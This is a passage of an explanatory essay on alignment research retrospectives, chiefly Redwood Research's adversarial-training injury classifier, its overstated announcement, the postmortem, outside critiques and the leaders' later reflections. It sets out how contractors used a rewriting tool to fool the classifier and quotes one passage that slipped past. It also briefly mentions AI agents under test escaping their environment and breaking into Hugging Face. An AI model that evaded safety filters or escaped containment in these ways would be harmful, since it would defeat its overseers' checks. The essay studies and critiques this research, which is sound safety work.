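# Published retrospectives and postmortems of alignment research projects

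## What a research retrospective is and how to judge one

In September 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research said its earlier announcement of a research result had been too positive. The correction appeared in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a post by team member dmz, and the group added a similar note to the top of the original announcement.

A retrospective is a public account, by the people who did the work or by someone else, of how a research project went and why it continued, changed or ended. A postmortem is a retrospective on a project that ended or missed its aim. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to find ways of checking that they do. It includes experiments on existing models and mathematics about systems that nobody has built yet. Its projects often start with an aim that nobody knows how to reach,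 so researchers have many shortfalls to write about.

### Where the accounts appear

Most retrospectives appear on three discussion sites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, the Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical alignment work, and the Effective Altruism Forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Other retrospectives appear on research organisations' websites or in podcast interviews.

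A retrospective has to report actions and their outcomes, and evaluate the choices behind them. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum each have a tag for the genre, with nearly the same definition. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* is for reflections on past actions that cover what went well, what went badly and what caused the failures. The Alignment Forum's tag of the same name, by Bloom, Sotala and Ravid, has the same wording. The EA Forum's *Postmortems and retrospectives* adds the lessons learned, the data gathered and a view on whether anyone should run a similar project again. LessWrong has a separate tag for posts that only describe a change of mind about the world.

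The *Postmortems & Retrospectives* tag is a poor index of alignment research. The list on GreaterWrong, an alternative view of LessWrong, includes posts on subjects as varied as spaced-repetition software in a classroom and winter solstice gatherings. Only a minority concern alignment work, such as those on a failed startup called AISafety.com and on Refine, an incubator for independent alignment researchers. The list also omits Redwood's post, which has tags for language models and adversarial training (searching for inputs on which a model fails, then training it on them) but not for postmortems.

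Few retrospectives are peer-reviewed papers. Redwood's project shows the usual split. Its technical results were published as a reviewed paper by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, while the account of what had disappointed the team was a forum post. One reason is that reviewers want more than a disappointing result. NeurIPS (2026) announced a "Negative Results" category in April 2026, but under its guidelines it is not enough for an experiment to have turned out worse than hoped. The finding must rest on deeper analysis, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict a popular belief. The two model papers that the organisers list both report discoveries rather than projects that missed their aim. One proves that a risk score cannot satisfy several criteria of fairness at once, and the other argues that classical explanations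 of why models generalise fail for deep networks.

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in September 2026, comes closer. Its editors say they want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". They also want each paper to make a claim that would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark. This requirement would exclude most accounts of a single experiment that went badly. Smaller venues exist too. *Position* (2024), an argument for embracing negative results in machine learning, mentions a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better! and an online journal that had seen little activity in recent years. In 2026, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) invited proofs that a method should not be expected to work, along with demonstrations of faulty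 data or misleading metrics.

All this rewards knowledge about methods. NeurIPS reviewers grade quality, clarity, significance and originality, and none of these clearly gives a team credit for explaining how it decided to stop or what it had spent by then. Authors also tend to favour good news without being pushed to. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a review of machine learning applied to the equations of fluid flow, found 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. The review covers one subfield outside alignment, but nothing suggests that alignment researchers are free of this bias.

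The founders of the Alignment Journal say that posting research online is very fast and in a few cases draws deep scrutiny from readers, but that anything except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. Readers of a retrospective posted on a forum therefore have to do much of the reviewing themselves.

### Two neighbouring kinds of document

A progress report lists what a team has produced. A retrospective compares that output with the team's aim, so the same work can look very different in the two. In *Conjecture*, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) looked back on the first eight months of their alignment company of the same name. They were proud of the software they had built for running and studying large language models, but classed it as a means to alignment research, not as progress in itself.

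An incident report explains a harmful event, whereas a retrospective assesses whether a line of research worked and was worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is an incident report about the episode in July 2026 when models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its purpose is to explain what happened, what the company learned and how it is responding. The term "postmortem" is used for incident reports as well as retrospectives, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the incident report a "technical post-mortem".

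### Negative and inconclusive results

What a postmortem can teach depends largely on whether the project's result was negative or inconclusive.

Suppose a team hopes that an AI model can review computer code and tell programs with a planted flaw from clean ones. The team shows the model 20 programs, half of them flawed. The model judges 11 correctly, about what guessing would give, and the team drops the idea. But even a reviewer with a true accuracy of 70% would get 11 or fewer right in about one in nine such tests. The model may also have been too small to follow the code, or the instructions may have confused it. This is an inconclusive result, meaning a failure that could be due to the idea or to its execution and so provides little evidence about the idea.

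Suppose the team tries again with 400 programs, and the model judges 220 correctly, or 55%. A reviewer with a true accuracy of 70% would average 280, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 9. A score of 220 is more than six standard deviations below that, too far for bad luck to explain. The larger sample doesn't rule out bad execution, because a model that cannot read code would also score poorly on 400 programs. So the team also shows the model each flawed passage on its own, and the model explains the flaw nearly every time. The team tries several sets of instructions and gets the same score. It now has a negative result, meaning evidence that a method does not do what the team hoped, from a test good enough to have detected success. The result covers only one model and one kind of flaw, and a stronger model might succeed next year.

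Mistaking an inconclusive result for a negative one leads people to abandon an idea that nobody has properly tested. It is just as easy to treat a negative result as inconclusive, because almost every failed project contains some step the team could have done better, and researchers attached to an idea can keep blaming the execution for years. Redwood's team judged its own outcome inconclusive because poor training choices could explain it. Whether a reader should accept such a verdict depends on how much the authors disclose.

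### Six candour checks

The yardstick for disclosure used from here on is a home-made one, a set of six questions called the candour checks.

1. Do the authors restate the original aim? If they do not, a reader cannot tell a shortfall from a success at something easier. *Weak baselines* includes "outcome switching" among the reporting biases it lists: authors plan to measure one thing and then report another. A link to the original plan is worth more than a recollection of it.

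2. Do they measure the shortfall? "Less than we hoped" can mean nearly there or nowhere near. A figure helps when the target stands next to it, and also the score of a baseline, the simple existing method that a new method has to beat. In a theoretical project the counterpart is an exact statement of what remains unproved.

3. Do they separate a bad idea from bad execution? It is easy to write that both played a part. A more useful account names the experiment that would tell the two apart, and says whether anyone has run it.

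4. Do they correct earlier claims where they made them? A new post reaches the people who happen to read it, while the old announcement goes on gathering readers through links and searches. Redwood's note at the top of its announcement is the sort of correction that counts.

5. Do they date the decision and say what triggered it? A decision point is a moment when a team could have continued, changed course or stopped, with the evidence it then had. LessWrong's page on the genre recommends asking whether one could have done better by reasoning better with the information available, and nobody can answer that without knowing what was available when. The trigger matters as well. A failed experiment is evidence about the method. The departure of a key researcher or a funder's refusal may be no evidence about it at all.

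6. Do they disclose the cost in money, people and time? If one person tried a method for two weeks and failed, the method remains mostly untested. The same failure after three years of work by ten people weighs a good deal more. Cost also tells other groups what a second attempt would require. For scale, the Alignment Journal's founders put a typical research paper in the United States at $50,000 to $200,000, salaries included.

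These questions assess how much a retrospective discloses, which doesn't necessarily reflect how careful the research was. Authors can pass all six checks and still be wrong about why their project failed, because they are explaining their own mistakes. They may also have good reasons to leave something out, such as protecting a colleague's privacy or avoiding the spread of a dangerous technique. A total score would hide these distinctions, so it is better to consider each answer separately.

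### Kinds of account, and the projects nobody can see

Retrospectives on alignment research fall into roughly six kinds. A team may write its own postmortem, as Redwood did. Outsiders may examine a group's work, or interview the people who did it to produce a kind of oral history. Researchers sometimes publish the experiments that made them change their priorities. Theorists describe the obstacle that stopped a proof or a proposed method. Organisations explain a change of strategy, and small projects and independent researchers write closing reports when the work or the money ends.

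A team writing about its own project knows what it tried and in what order, but it has a reputation and often a funding application to protect. An outside critic can be blunter but usually has to guess at budgets and motives. When both kinds of account exist for the same project, comparing them is more informative than reading either alone.

The main limit on all such comparisons is selection, because they cover only projects that researchers chose to write about or critics chose to examine. Other work certainly goes unreported. After talking to many researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, Leahy and colleagues concluded that a wealth of knowledge lay in short experiments and unpublished research. Readers therefore cannot work out from the published accounts how often alignment projects fail, or whether the teams that wrote no account failed for the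 same reasons as the teams that did.

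## A team's own postmortem: Redwood Research's injury classifier

In May 2022, Redwood Research announced a system that continued short stories and almost never injured a character. Four months later, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim. Most of the measurements had stayed the same, but readers had pushed the team to change its mind about what to compare them with. The paper, the announcement, an interview and the postmortem are all public, so anyone can follow the change. Daniel Ziegler, who led the team and was first author of the paper, wrote the postmortem under the username dmz.

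### The task and what it stood for

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. Redwood's definition of injury covered illness, death, and any new harm to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an injury already in the story was worse than it had seemed.

Four weeks before the postmortem, Ziegler explained how such a task could bear on the risks from advanced AI in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). He split alignment into two problems, a division he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had also proposed the project. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether an advanced system's action was good. The second is that, even if they can tell, checking every action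 may be too slow or expensive once the system is in use, and a single bad action by a powerful system could be irreversible. The injury task mostly set aside the first problem, because people can usually recognise an injury in a story, and concentrated on making failures extremely rare.

Redwood used injury as a proxy for catastrophe because it is a specific kind of behaviour that can turn up in almost any context, and nobody can write a program that defines it exactly. Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked, whereas most academic research on adversarial examples allows only tiny changes to an input, such as alterations to an image that a person cannot see. One reason Ziegler relied on human judges was that researchers might be tempted to run an automatic test for injury an enormous number of times, which they could not do with a real catastrophe.

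### The generator and the filter

Redwood built the system from two language models. The generator was a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on an archive of fan fiction. The classifier, with 304 million parameters, scored how likely each proposed sentence was to introduce an injury, given the story so far. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, for up to 100 attempts. The team never trained the generator to avoid injuries.

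Early on, the team trained the generator on the first part of the archive without noticing that the files were in alphabetical order, so it learned disproportionately from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that by the time the team noticed, all its data came from this generator, and the team decided not to start again. He thought the tests may have covered too narrow a range of injuries, and that a weaker generator may have made it easier to filter sentences without lowering their quality.

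Much of the system's safety came from a strict threshold for rejecting sentences. Rejecting everything would be safe but useless, so Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that left the writing about as good as before. They paid contractors to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. If the contractors preferred the filtered sentence 50% of the time, filtering had not reduced quality, and the team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate to stay above 48%. The resulting thresholds were around 0.2%, meaning the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a one-in-500 chance of injury. At this setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and more than half of everything the generator proposed in practice. In a direct test on 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentences were still preferred in about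 49% of comparisons.

The filter could be this strict with little loss of quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Filan contrasted fiction with Go, where a player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a strict filter would do noticeable damage on tasks with less freedom.

### Three kinds of adversary

Adversarial training needs someone or something to find the classifier's mistakes. Contractors did this first, using a web page that displayed the classifier's score for whatever they wrote. They tried to write passages that contained an injury but scored below 5%. This gave the team 1,492 training examples.

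To get more out of each example, the team then used GPT-3, a larger language model, to paraphrase the passages. People labelled the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which is much faster than writing new passages. This added 12,514 examples, but the labellers judged only 21% of them injurious.

In the last round, contractors used a rewriting tool to edit existing violent passages, trying to fool the classifier without removing the injury. The tool highlighted the words likely to influence the classifier's score most. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This round produced 4,904 training examples. When comparing classifiers from successive rounds, the team kept the total at 166,210 examples by removing ordinary ones as it added adversarial ones, so that a later classifier could not perform better simply because it had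 seen more data.

The team also tried automated attacks, and Ziegler told Filan that many of the attacks in the research literature were not very good. An automated attack can also lower the classifier's score by accidentally removing the injury, so a person has to check the result. If another model could check this reliably, the team should have used that model as its classifier. A language model trained to write adversarial passages did no better. It often wrote harmless passages that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output lacked variety.

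### What the team measured

Ziegler and his colleagues measured the classifier's reliability in two ways, which he connected loosely to two ways a deceptive AI system might behave well in training and badly afterwards. The first was how hard it was for a person to construct an input on which the classifier failed. This was meant to imitate a system that might wait for a clear sign that training was over before misbehaving. The second was how often the classifier let an injury through on ordinary stories, which he connected to a system that might misbehave at random, but so rarely that nobody would catch it in training.

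Before filtering, about 2.4% of the test completions for ordinary stories introduced an injury. With the baseline classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples, the estimated rate fell to 0.003%. With the classifier from the last round of adversarial training, it was 0.002%.

The team had to adjust these rates because the system keeps drawing completions until the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. The team gave each prompt a weight of one divided by the share of its completions that the classifier accepted, so a battle scene with 19 out of 20 completions rejected would count 20 times. Ziegler told Filan that the team realised it needed to do this only after collecting the labels. The adjustment let the team use one set of labels to evaluate all four classifiers.

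The filter therefore cut injuries by a factor of about 800, but adversarial training did not measurably contribute. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages in the test. The estimates of 0.003% and 0.002% differ only because the missed passages had different weights. Their 95% intervals, zero to 0.007% and zero to about 0.006%, overlap almost completely.

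An improvement from adversarial training would have been hard to detect in any case. The baseline missed two injuries, and a perfect classifier would have missed none. But a classifier that misses two on average will miss none about one time in seven by chance, so even a perfect score would not have been convincing evidence of improvement. A test ten times as large would have helped, but labelling a million examples would have cost over $300,000, at the roughly 33 cents per example implied by Redwood's own cost estimate.

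The measure of attack difficulty left more room for improvement. Contractors using the rewriting tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier classifiers, and the passages that fooled it usually fooled the earlier ones too. This suggested that each round of training had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

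### The cost comparison

The team's announcement compared the cost of finding one classifier mistake with and without the rewriting tool. The baseline classifier failed on 0.003% of ordinary examples, so a researcher would have to draw and label about 30,000 of them to find one mistake, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. The team described this as about 1,000 times cheaper.

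A reader objected that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison, because contractors without the tool would also find failures far faster than random sampling. The team agreed and later tested contractors without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues report that these contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier, or about $12 at the rate implied by $8 for 13 minutes.

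| Way of finding one failure in the baseline classifier | Effort | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw ordinary examples and label them | 30,000 examples | $10,000 |
| Contractor without the tool | 20 minutes | $12 |
| Contractor with the tool | 13 minutes | $8 |

Most of the factor of 1,250 therefore came from asking a person to look for a failure, which made the search about 800 times faster. The tool made it about 1.5 times faster again. Against the final classifier, the tool cut the time from 44 minutes to 26, a factor of 1.7, which dmz rounds to two.

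The comparison with random sampling shows that a system can look almost perfect on ordinary inputs even though a contractor can break it in 15 minutes, which is a good argument for testing systems by attacking them. But random sampling finds failures that would occur in normal use, while the contractors could write sentences that the generator would hardly ever produce.

Some readers of the announcement took its large numbers as a measure of how much adversarial training had strengthened the classifier. One congratulated the team on reducing failures by three orders of magnitude, and another couldn't see how anyone could call such a gain a mere doubling. Others attributed the figure either to the filter's effect on ordinary stories or to the saving from looking for failures with tools instead of sampling at random. Neither explanation concerned the improvement from adversarial training, for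 which the best available figure was an increase from 13 to 26 minutes. The announcement included this weak result among much more impressive ones, and warned that the failure rates had large error bars.

### Habryka's question

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked in a comment on the announcement whether the project had worked. He understood the paper to show that the effort needed to construct a failure had only doubled. He had hoped it would increase by many orders of magnitude, enough to make failures impossible for an unaided person to find. He wrote that a series of doublings might add up to real safety, but that the first was probably the easiest. He was also puzzled to find little discussion of this in either the post or the paper.

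The project was still far from what he hoped for. Raising the time needed to find one failure from 13 minutes to more than 200 hours would take ten doublings, and the project had achieved one of those doublings.

The team replied that it wished it had addressed the question in the post. It said it had made real progress on defence, though less than it had hoped, and thought it had made more on attack. It guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, and that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. It attributed some of the weakness to the classifier's small size, since 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not much for such a small model to learn from.

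The follow-up experiment roughly measured both quantities the team had guessed. The tool's advantage was less than twofold, not tenfold, at least for the fairly weak examples that contractors usually found. Unaided contractors took 44 minutes to break the final classifier, but this doesn't quite refute the guess of several hours, because the team had meant clear failures and the contractors mostly found ambiguous ones. dmz still expected the tool to help much more with blatant injuries, which took many rounds of word replacement to disguise, but the team had not measured this.

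By the August interview, Ziegler was less upbeat. He told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hope of many nines of reliability, such as 99.999%. Adversarial training hadn't measurably improved reliability on ordinary stories, which he said was not so surprising in hindsight. It had made the classifier more robust to the attacks it was trained on, but other attacks probably still worked.

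### What the postmortem added

The postmortem appeared on 17 September 2022. In it, dmz says plainly that the project missed its original aim of building a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. dmz then reports two findings that make the result look worse than it had in May.

The first concerns what the classifier had learned. It had trained on thousands of disguised injuries. The team tested it on rewritten passages kept out of training, counting a passage as judged safe if the classifier put the chance of injury below 50%. The classifier judged more than 99% of them safe. Labellers had marked 79% of the equivalent training passages as injurious, so the classifier was scoring nearly all the new injuries as probably harmless.

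The 79% is hard to reconcile with the paper, where Ziegler and colleagues report 62% for the tool-assisted training examples and 67% for those they held out. The team treated passages labelled "Unsure" as injurious during training, which might account for the gap, but neither document explains it. The conclusion holds with any of these percentages.

At the strict threshold of about 0.2%, the same classifier rejected nearly all of these passages, according to the paper's appendix. Together, the two results suggest that adversarial training raised the scores for disguised injuries only slightly from near zero. That was enough to trigger an extremely cautious filter, but a model that understood the passages should have given them much higher scores.

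The other finding was a one-sentence completion that Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, produced after around 40 minutes of attacking the classifier with the rewriting tool. It began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with a string of irrelevant words about patrol vehicles and espionage. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

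This undercut one of the paper's more encouraging observations, that the contractors' successful attacks on later classifiers were less blatant than those on earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign of greater robustness, but their evidence was thin, since one researcher had rated ten passages for each classifier. They also acknowledged that team members could construct worse examples than the contractors did. The appendix includes a passage in which a character's heart explodes, which took a researcher about an hour to find and has almost the same opening as Thomas's. The two passages show that a determined person could still find a blatant failure within a few hours. They are probably variations on one trick, so they do not show how many such tricks exist.

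### The suspected causes

dmz offers three explanations for the shortfall, under a label warning that they are informed speculation.

Most of the adversarial examples were borderline. In one that dmz calls typical, a character says that someone else made it look easy yesterday, and the reader has to work out from the previous sentences that "it" means slitting a throat. The contractors were following instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury borderline. The classifier was therefore trained on few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries, so it is unsurprising that it missed Thomas's exploding eyes. With hindsight, the team would have rewarded contractors for finding the most extreme failures.

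The broad definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had used a narrow definition for the final test and a broader one for training, to create a margin of safety. Instead it used the same broad definition for both, so the test counted misses on cases where people could reasonably disagree. For example, in the large test on ordinary stories, four passages were each missed by at least one classifier. Redwood's researchers thought only one of the four was clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. The two it missed were a remark that someone hadn't looked so good last time and an indirect hint that a person had died.

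The second explanation is that the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and used it repeatedly. Retraining after every small batch might have blocked each tactic quickly and forced the contractors to explore. With so few updates, the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries in them. dmz suspects that this accounts for much of the measured gain in robustness. If so, even the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes overstates what the training achieved, because an attacker with a different style would have found failures more easily.

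The third explanation is about the task, which a classifier can fail simply because it doesn't understand a sentence. A bigger model would understand more and score better, but that would be little evidence about alignment, which concerns what a system does with the abilities it has. The catastrophes that worried the team, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require skill. A system that can do that should also be able to refrain from it. To make the experiment more like those cases, the team could have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then rarely fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some understanding of injuries.

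Quintin Pope, a reader, gave Thomas's example to GPT-3. It missed the injury when he asked directly whether the passage contained violence or injury, but found it when he had it work through the passage piece by piece. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. He said the relevant test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had also failed at first, so the change in method had made the difference, and agreed that it would be interesting to attack the improved version. His quick test supports the idea that lack of understanding caused some of the failures, but it isn't evidence that a model that understands text better would withstand 40 minutes of deliberate attack.

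### Why the team denied having a negative result

The team did not claim a negative result, since its own training choices might have been to blame for the outcome. According to dmz, the project shows only that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting. It gives little evidence about how well a better-executed project would do on a more suitable task, and the team remained excited about adversarial training.

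The first follow-up finding best supports this verdict. A fair trial of adversarial training needs a classifier that at least fits its training data, and this one hardly learned from its failures. The test on ordinary stories was also too small to detect an improvement over such a strong baseline.

Caution is still warranted because the team had listed several plausible mistakes but had not corrected any of them to see whether the result improved. It also had good reason to prefer an explanation that left its main research direction intact. The project does seem to justify the more modest negative conclusion that three rounds of attacks, a small classifier and infrequent retraining did not produce a robust filter, even for a task chosen to be simple. That would be useful to anyone planning to copy the method, though it leaves open whether a better one exists.

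The team planned experiments that could disprove some of its explanations for what went wrong. Among other things, it planned to test whether training on weak attacks protects a model against strong ones, and how much frequent updating matters.

### Correcting the record

Besides the note at the top of the announcement, the team added another above a discussion of conceptual lessons, saying that the questions were subtler than it had thought and that it no longer completely stands by its claims. One of those claims was that training a model to attack the classifier would be pointless. The team had argued that if both started with the same knowledge, the classifier could have learned to avoid any weakness that the attacker could learn to exploit. Filan had challenged a version of this argument in the interview, because people would label the attacker's discoveries and so add new information.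 Ziegler conceded that the team had perhaps overstated its case, but he still doubted that such an attacker could find failures reliably without extra data.

The team also revised the paper. After the postmortem, it said it was about to release a version with the experiment comparing contractors with and without the tool, and the conference version includes that experiment. Its abstract reports that attack times rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The abstract omits both the thousandfold saving and the 0.003% failure rate, the latter of which is in an appendix with its wide error bars. Ziegler and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and say that adversarial training did not eliminate all failures. In the announcement, they had called it progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deception by AI systems.

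The team also made a smaller revision to its explanation of why it used human attackers. The announcement had said that no program could determine for certain whether a passage contained an injury. One reader quoted that sentence and asked why the team had not tried automated attacks that preserve a passage's meaning. In the conference version, the team adds that much other work restricts itself to small changes and assumes that these leave the correct answer unchanged, which at least makes clear that the team was unwilling to assume this.

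The postmortem omits some known mistakes. One is the accidental reliance on Alex Rider stories, which Ziegler discussed in his interview with Filan and which the paper's appendix also describes. Another is that, because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers of the test data had no "Unsure" option and had to mark doubtful passages as either injurious or safe. According to the appendix, this is one reason why so many of the test attacks look borderline.

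### Stopping instead of repairing

Another reader, Rubi J. Hudson, asked why the project was over if the team had so many ideas about what had gone wrong. dmz answered that the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings. Changing the definition of injury and training the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway.

The team moved to tasks on which a program could check the answers, reversing one of the project's main design choices. Only four weeks earlier, Ziegler had defended human judgement to Filan as more realistic and as something research would have to confront at some point, while accepting that work without it was also reasonable. Waiting for contractors had made each round of attacks slow, which makes several of the team's suspected mistakes, especially the single update, easier to make. Automatic checking would let the team run many more rounds, but the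 new tasks would lack the fuzziness that had made injury an attractive stand-in for catastrophe.

The answer to Hudson gives a reason for the choice but no date. The postmortem also omits the project's total cost, which is the weakest part of its disclosure under the candour checks. The other documents give only partial information about cost. The paper has 12 authors, and improving the classifier took several months. More than 100 people labelled passages, although 25 of them did over 95% of the labelling. The final training runs used about 1,200 GPU-hours, a small amount of computing. Staff time and labelling were probably the main expenses, but the team published no total for either.

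Reactions to the postmortem were mostly warm. Nathan Helm-Burger worried it might be too harsh, since an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one, and thought a generator trained to avoid violence was still a reasonable next step. In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2022, Habryka, whose question had started the public correction, called the project reasonable and the postmortem great. He praised the team for not always trying to present its research in a positive light, and believed Redwood had made no similar errors since. He was well placed to judge whether the team had answered his question, but he was not a detached reviewer, because dmz thanks him for detailed feedback on a draft of the post.

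## Redwood seen by outside critics in 2023 and by its leaders in 2026

The classifier postmortem covered one project and did not give its cost. Six months later, at the end of March 2023, a group of anonymous critics posted an assessment of Redwood as a whole on the EA Forum, with figures for its finances and staff. In January 2026, two of Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, released a nearly four-hour podcast. They discussed the classifier project again and explained why Redwood had given up its next big research programme, in interpretability.

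### What the critics reported

The critics described themselves as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, and others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise and warned readers not to assume they had nothing to gain. They sent Redwood a draft before posting and thanked it for its corrections.

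Outside critics in 2023 counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood Research since 2021. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave $20 million of this in two grants, the first when Redwood had hardly any research to show. In October 2021, Redwood had ten staff and said it aimed to grow.

One commenter assessing the critics' argument treated the whole $20 million as the cost of Redwood's research. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that about a third of the money was for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organisations. The critics had mentioned this split in their post, but they edited it to make this clearer and suggested using $14 million instead.

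The difference affects one of the critics' main comparisons. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley that received about $3 million a year, but not 3.5 times the output. That ratio seems to be based on all $21 million, spread over two years. With $14 million, it drops to about 2.3. The critics also acknowledged that the two groups had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

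The critics also worried about how close Redwood was to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's co-chief executive, sat on Redwood's board. Many of the funder's staff worked at Constellation, and the critics reported personal relationships between people at the two organisations. They suggested that these ties might partly explain why such a young group had received so much money. One commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible.

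The critics said the research team had varied between six and 15 people over two years, and that around ten people had left, some in layoffs. They said Redwood had changed its agenda at least twice and had let several staff go each time. They credited it with being willing to drop work that wasn't succeeding, but thought more senior machine-learning researchers would have spared it some of the disruption. They also made allegations about working conditions, based on confidential conversations that readers could not check. Redwood told them privately that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture.

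Commenters disputed several of the critics' judgements. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected to their description of Shlegeris as having a limited background in machine learning. He considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with a doctorate in the field, although weaker at experiments. Some of the critics revised their opinion in response. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called it unfair to use his own work as evidence that independent researchers could match Redwood's best paper at far lower cost.

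Thomas accepted one of the central complaints. He wrote that Redwood's output was too low, largely because of its organisational structure and management practices.

### A bad problem or bad execution

The critics were not surprised that the injury classifier fell short. For almost a decade, hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried to make image classifiers withstand changes that a person can barely see, and the best model on a standard leaderboard still classified fewer than half of the altered images correctly. Redwood let its attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought a proper literature review and some conversations with specialists would have saved a lot of time and money.

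Steinhardt replied that anyone could tell a similar story about any ambitious project after it failed. People had warned him that some of his most successful projects would not work. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem and that its failures were in execution, because it could have found out much sooner that its approaches were unlikely to succeed. The critics answered that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem, and edited the post. They still thought the team should have had a new idea before entering such a well-studied area.

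While defending Redwood, Steinhardt disclosed that after the paper, the team had tried the experiments in simpler settings promised in the postmortem, with him as an adviser, and had stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted. He thought one or two months should have been enough to make that decision. The team had also spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard issue in the literature, which supports the critics' advice.

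He also thought the project had taken on two hard goals at once: withstanding attackers who could write anything, and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. He remembered Redwood including the second goal somewhat arbitrarily. Ziegler had defended human judgement in 2022 as a realistic feature of the task, so the project's leader and its adviser remembered the importance of this choice quite differently.

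Another commenter thought that image classifiers were the wrong comparison. Meta and others had already done similar work on text, with people writing examples to fool a model. Someone who worked on Redwood's project replied that fooling Meta's model by hand took about ten minutes, whereas they had needed Redwood's tools to fool the injury classifier. This is only one person's experience, and Redwood's contractors broke the final classifier without tools in 44 minutes on average. Still, the reply suggests that the project repeated earlier failures less than the critics had implied.

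### The leaders on the classifier

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were harder on the project than Steinhardt or the postmortem had been. Shlegeris, Redwood's first chief technology officer, said the project had gone surprisingly badly and had little influence. Anthropic later built "constitutional classifiers", filters that stop people from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. Redwood had attempted something close to this. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether Redwood's paper had helped with Anthropic's work, and Perez said it had not, or not very much.

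Shlegeris also supplied some of the missing information on cost. All of Redwood's technical staff, about six people at first and then more, worked on the classifier for the first six months, starting in mid-2021. Four people then finished it. That makes about four and a half person-years, and probably more, by the announcement in May 2022. The critics had put the salary of a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood at $150,000 to $250,000, so staff alone may have cost $700,000 to $1.1 million. This rough estimate excludes labelling contractors and overheads.

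Shlegeris gave a new explanation for the overly positive announcement. Redwood wanted to become the natural home for AI safety researchers and was competing for recruits with Anthropic, which had started recently. He felt at the time that Anthropic was presenting itself and its work dishonestly, and that Redwood had to project strength to compete. He called this foolish and said he regretted it. He thought Redwood should have held to very high standards of accuracy, which would have attracted people who also cared about accuracy. He also said that Karnofsky had been the most helpful critic of the announcement. The critics of 2023 had seen Karnofsky's seat on the board as a possible conflict of interest, but in this case it seems to have helped get a mistake corrected.

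The postmortem included none of this. dmz had explained that the claims were too strong, but not why the team had wanted to make them. A reader in 2022 could easily have thought the team had simply made an honest mistake in choosing comparisons. That may still be most of the explanation, since Shlegeris said he was not heavily involved in presenting the paper.

In hindsight, he wished Redwood had assumed that its first machine-learning paper would be bad. It could then have chosen a month-long project, published something, and learned from the whole process. This is close to Steinhardt's complaint about slow decisions. The critics recommended hiring more experienced people, which Redwood could have done while also starting with a short project.

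### From the classifier to interpretability

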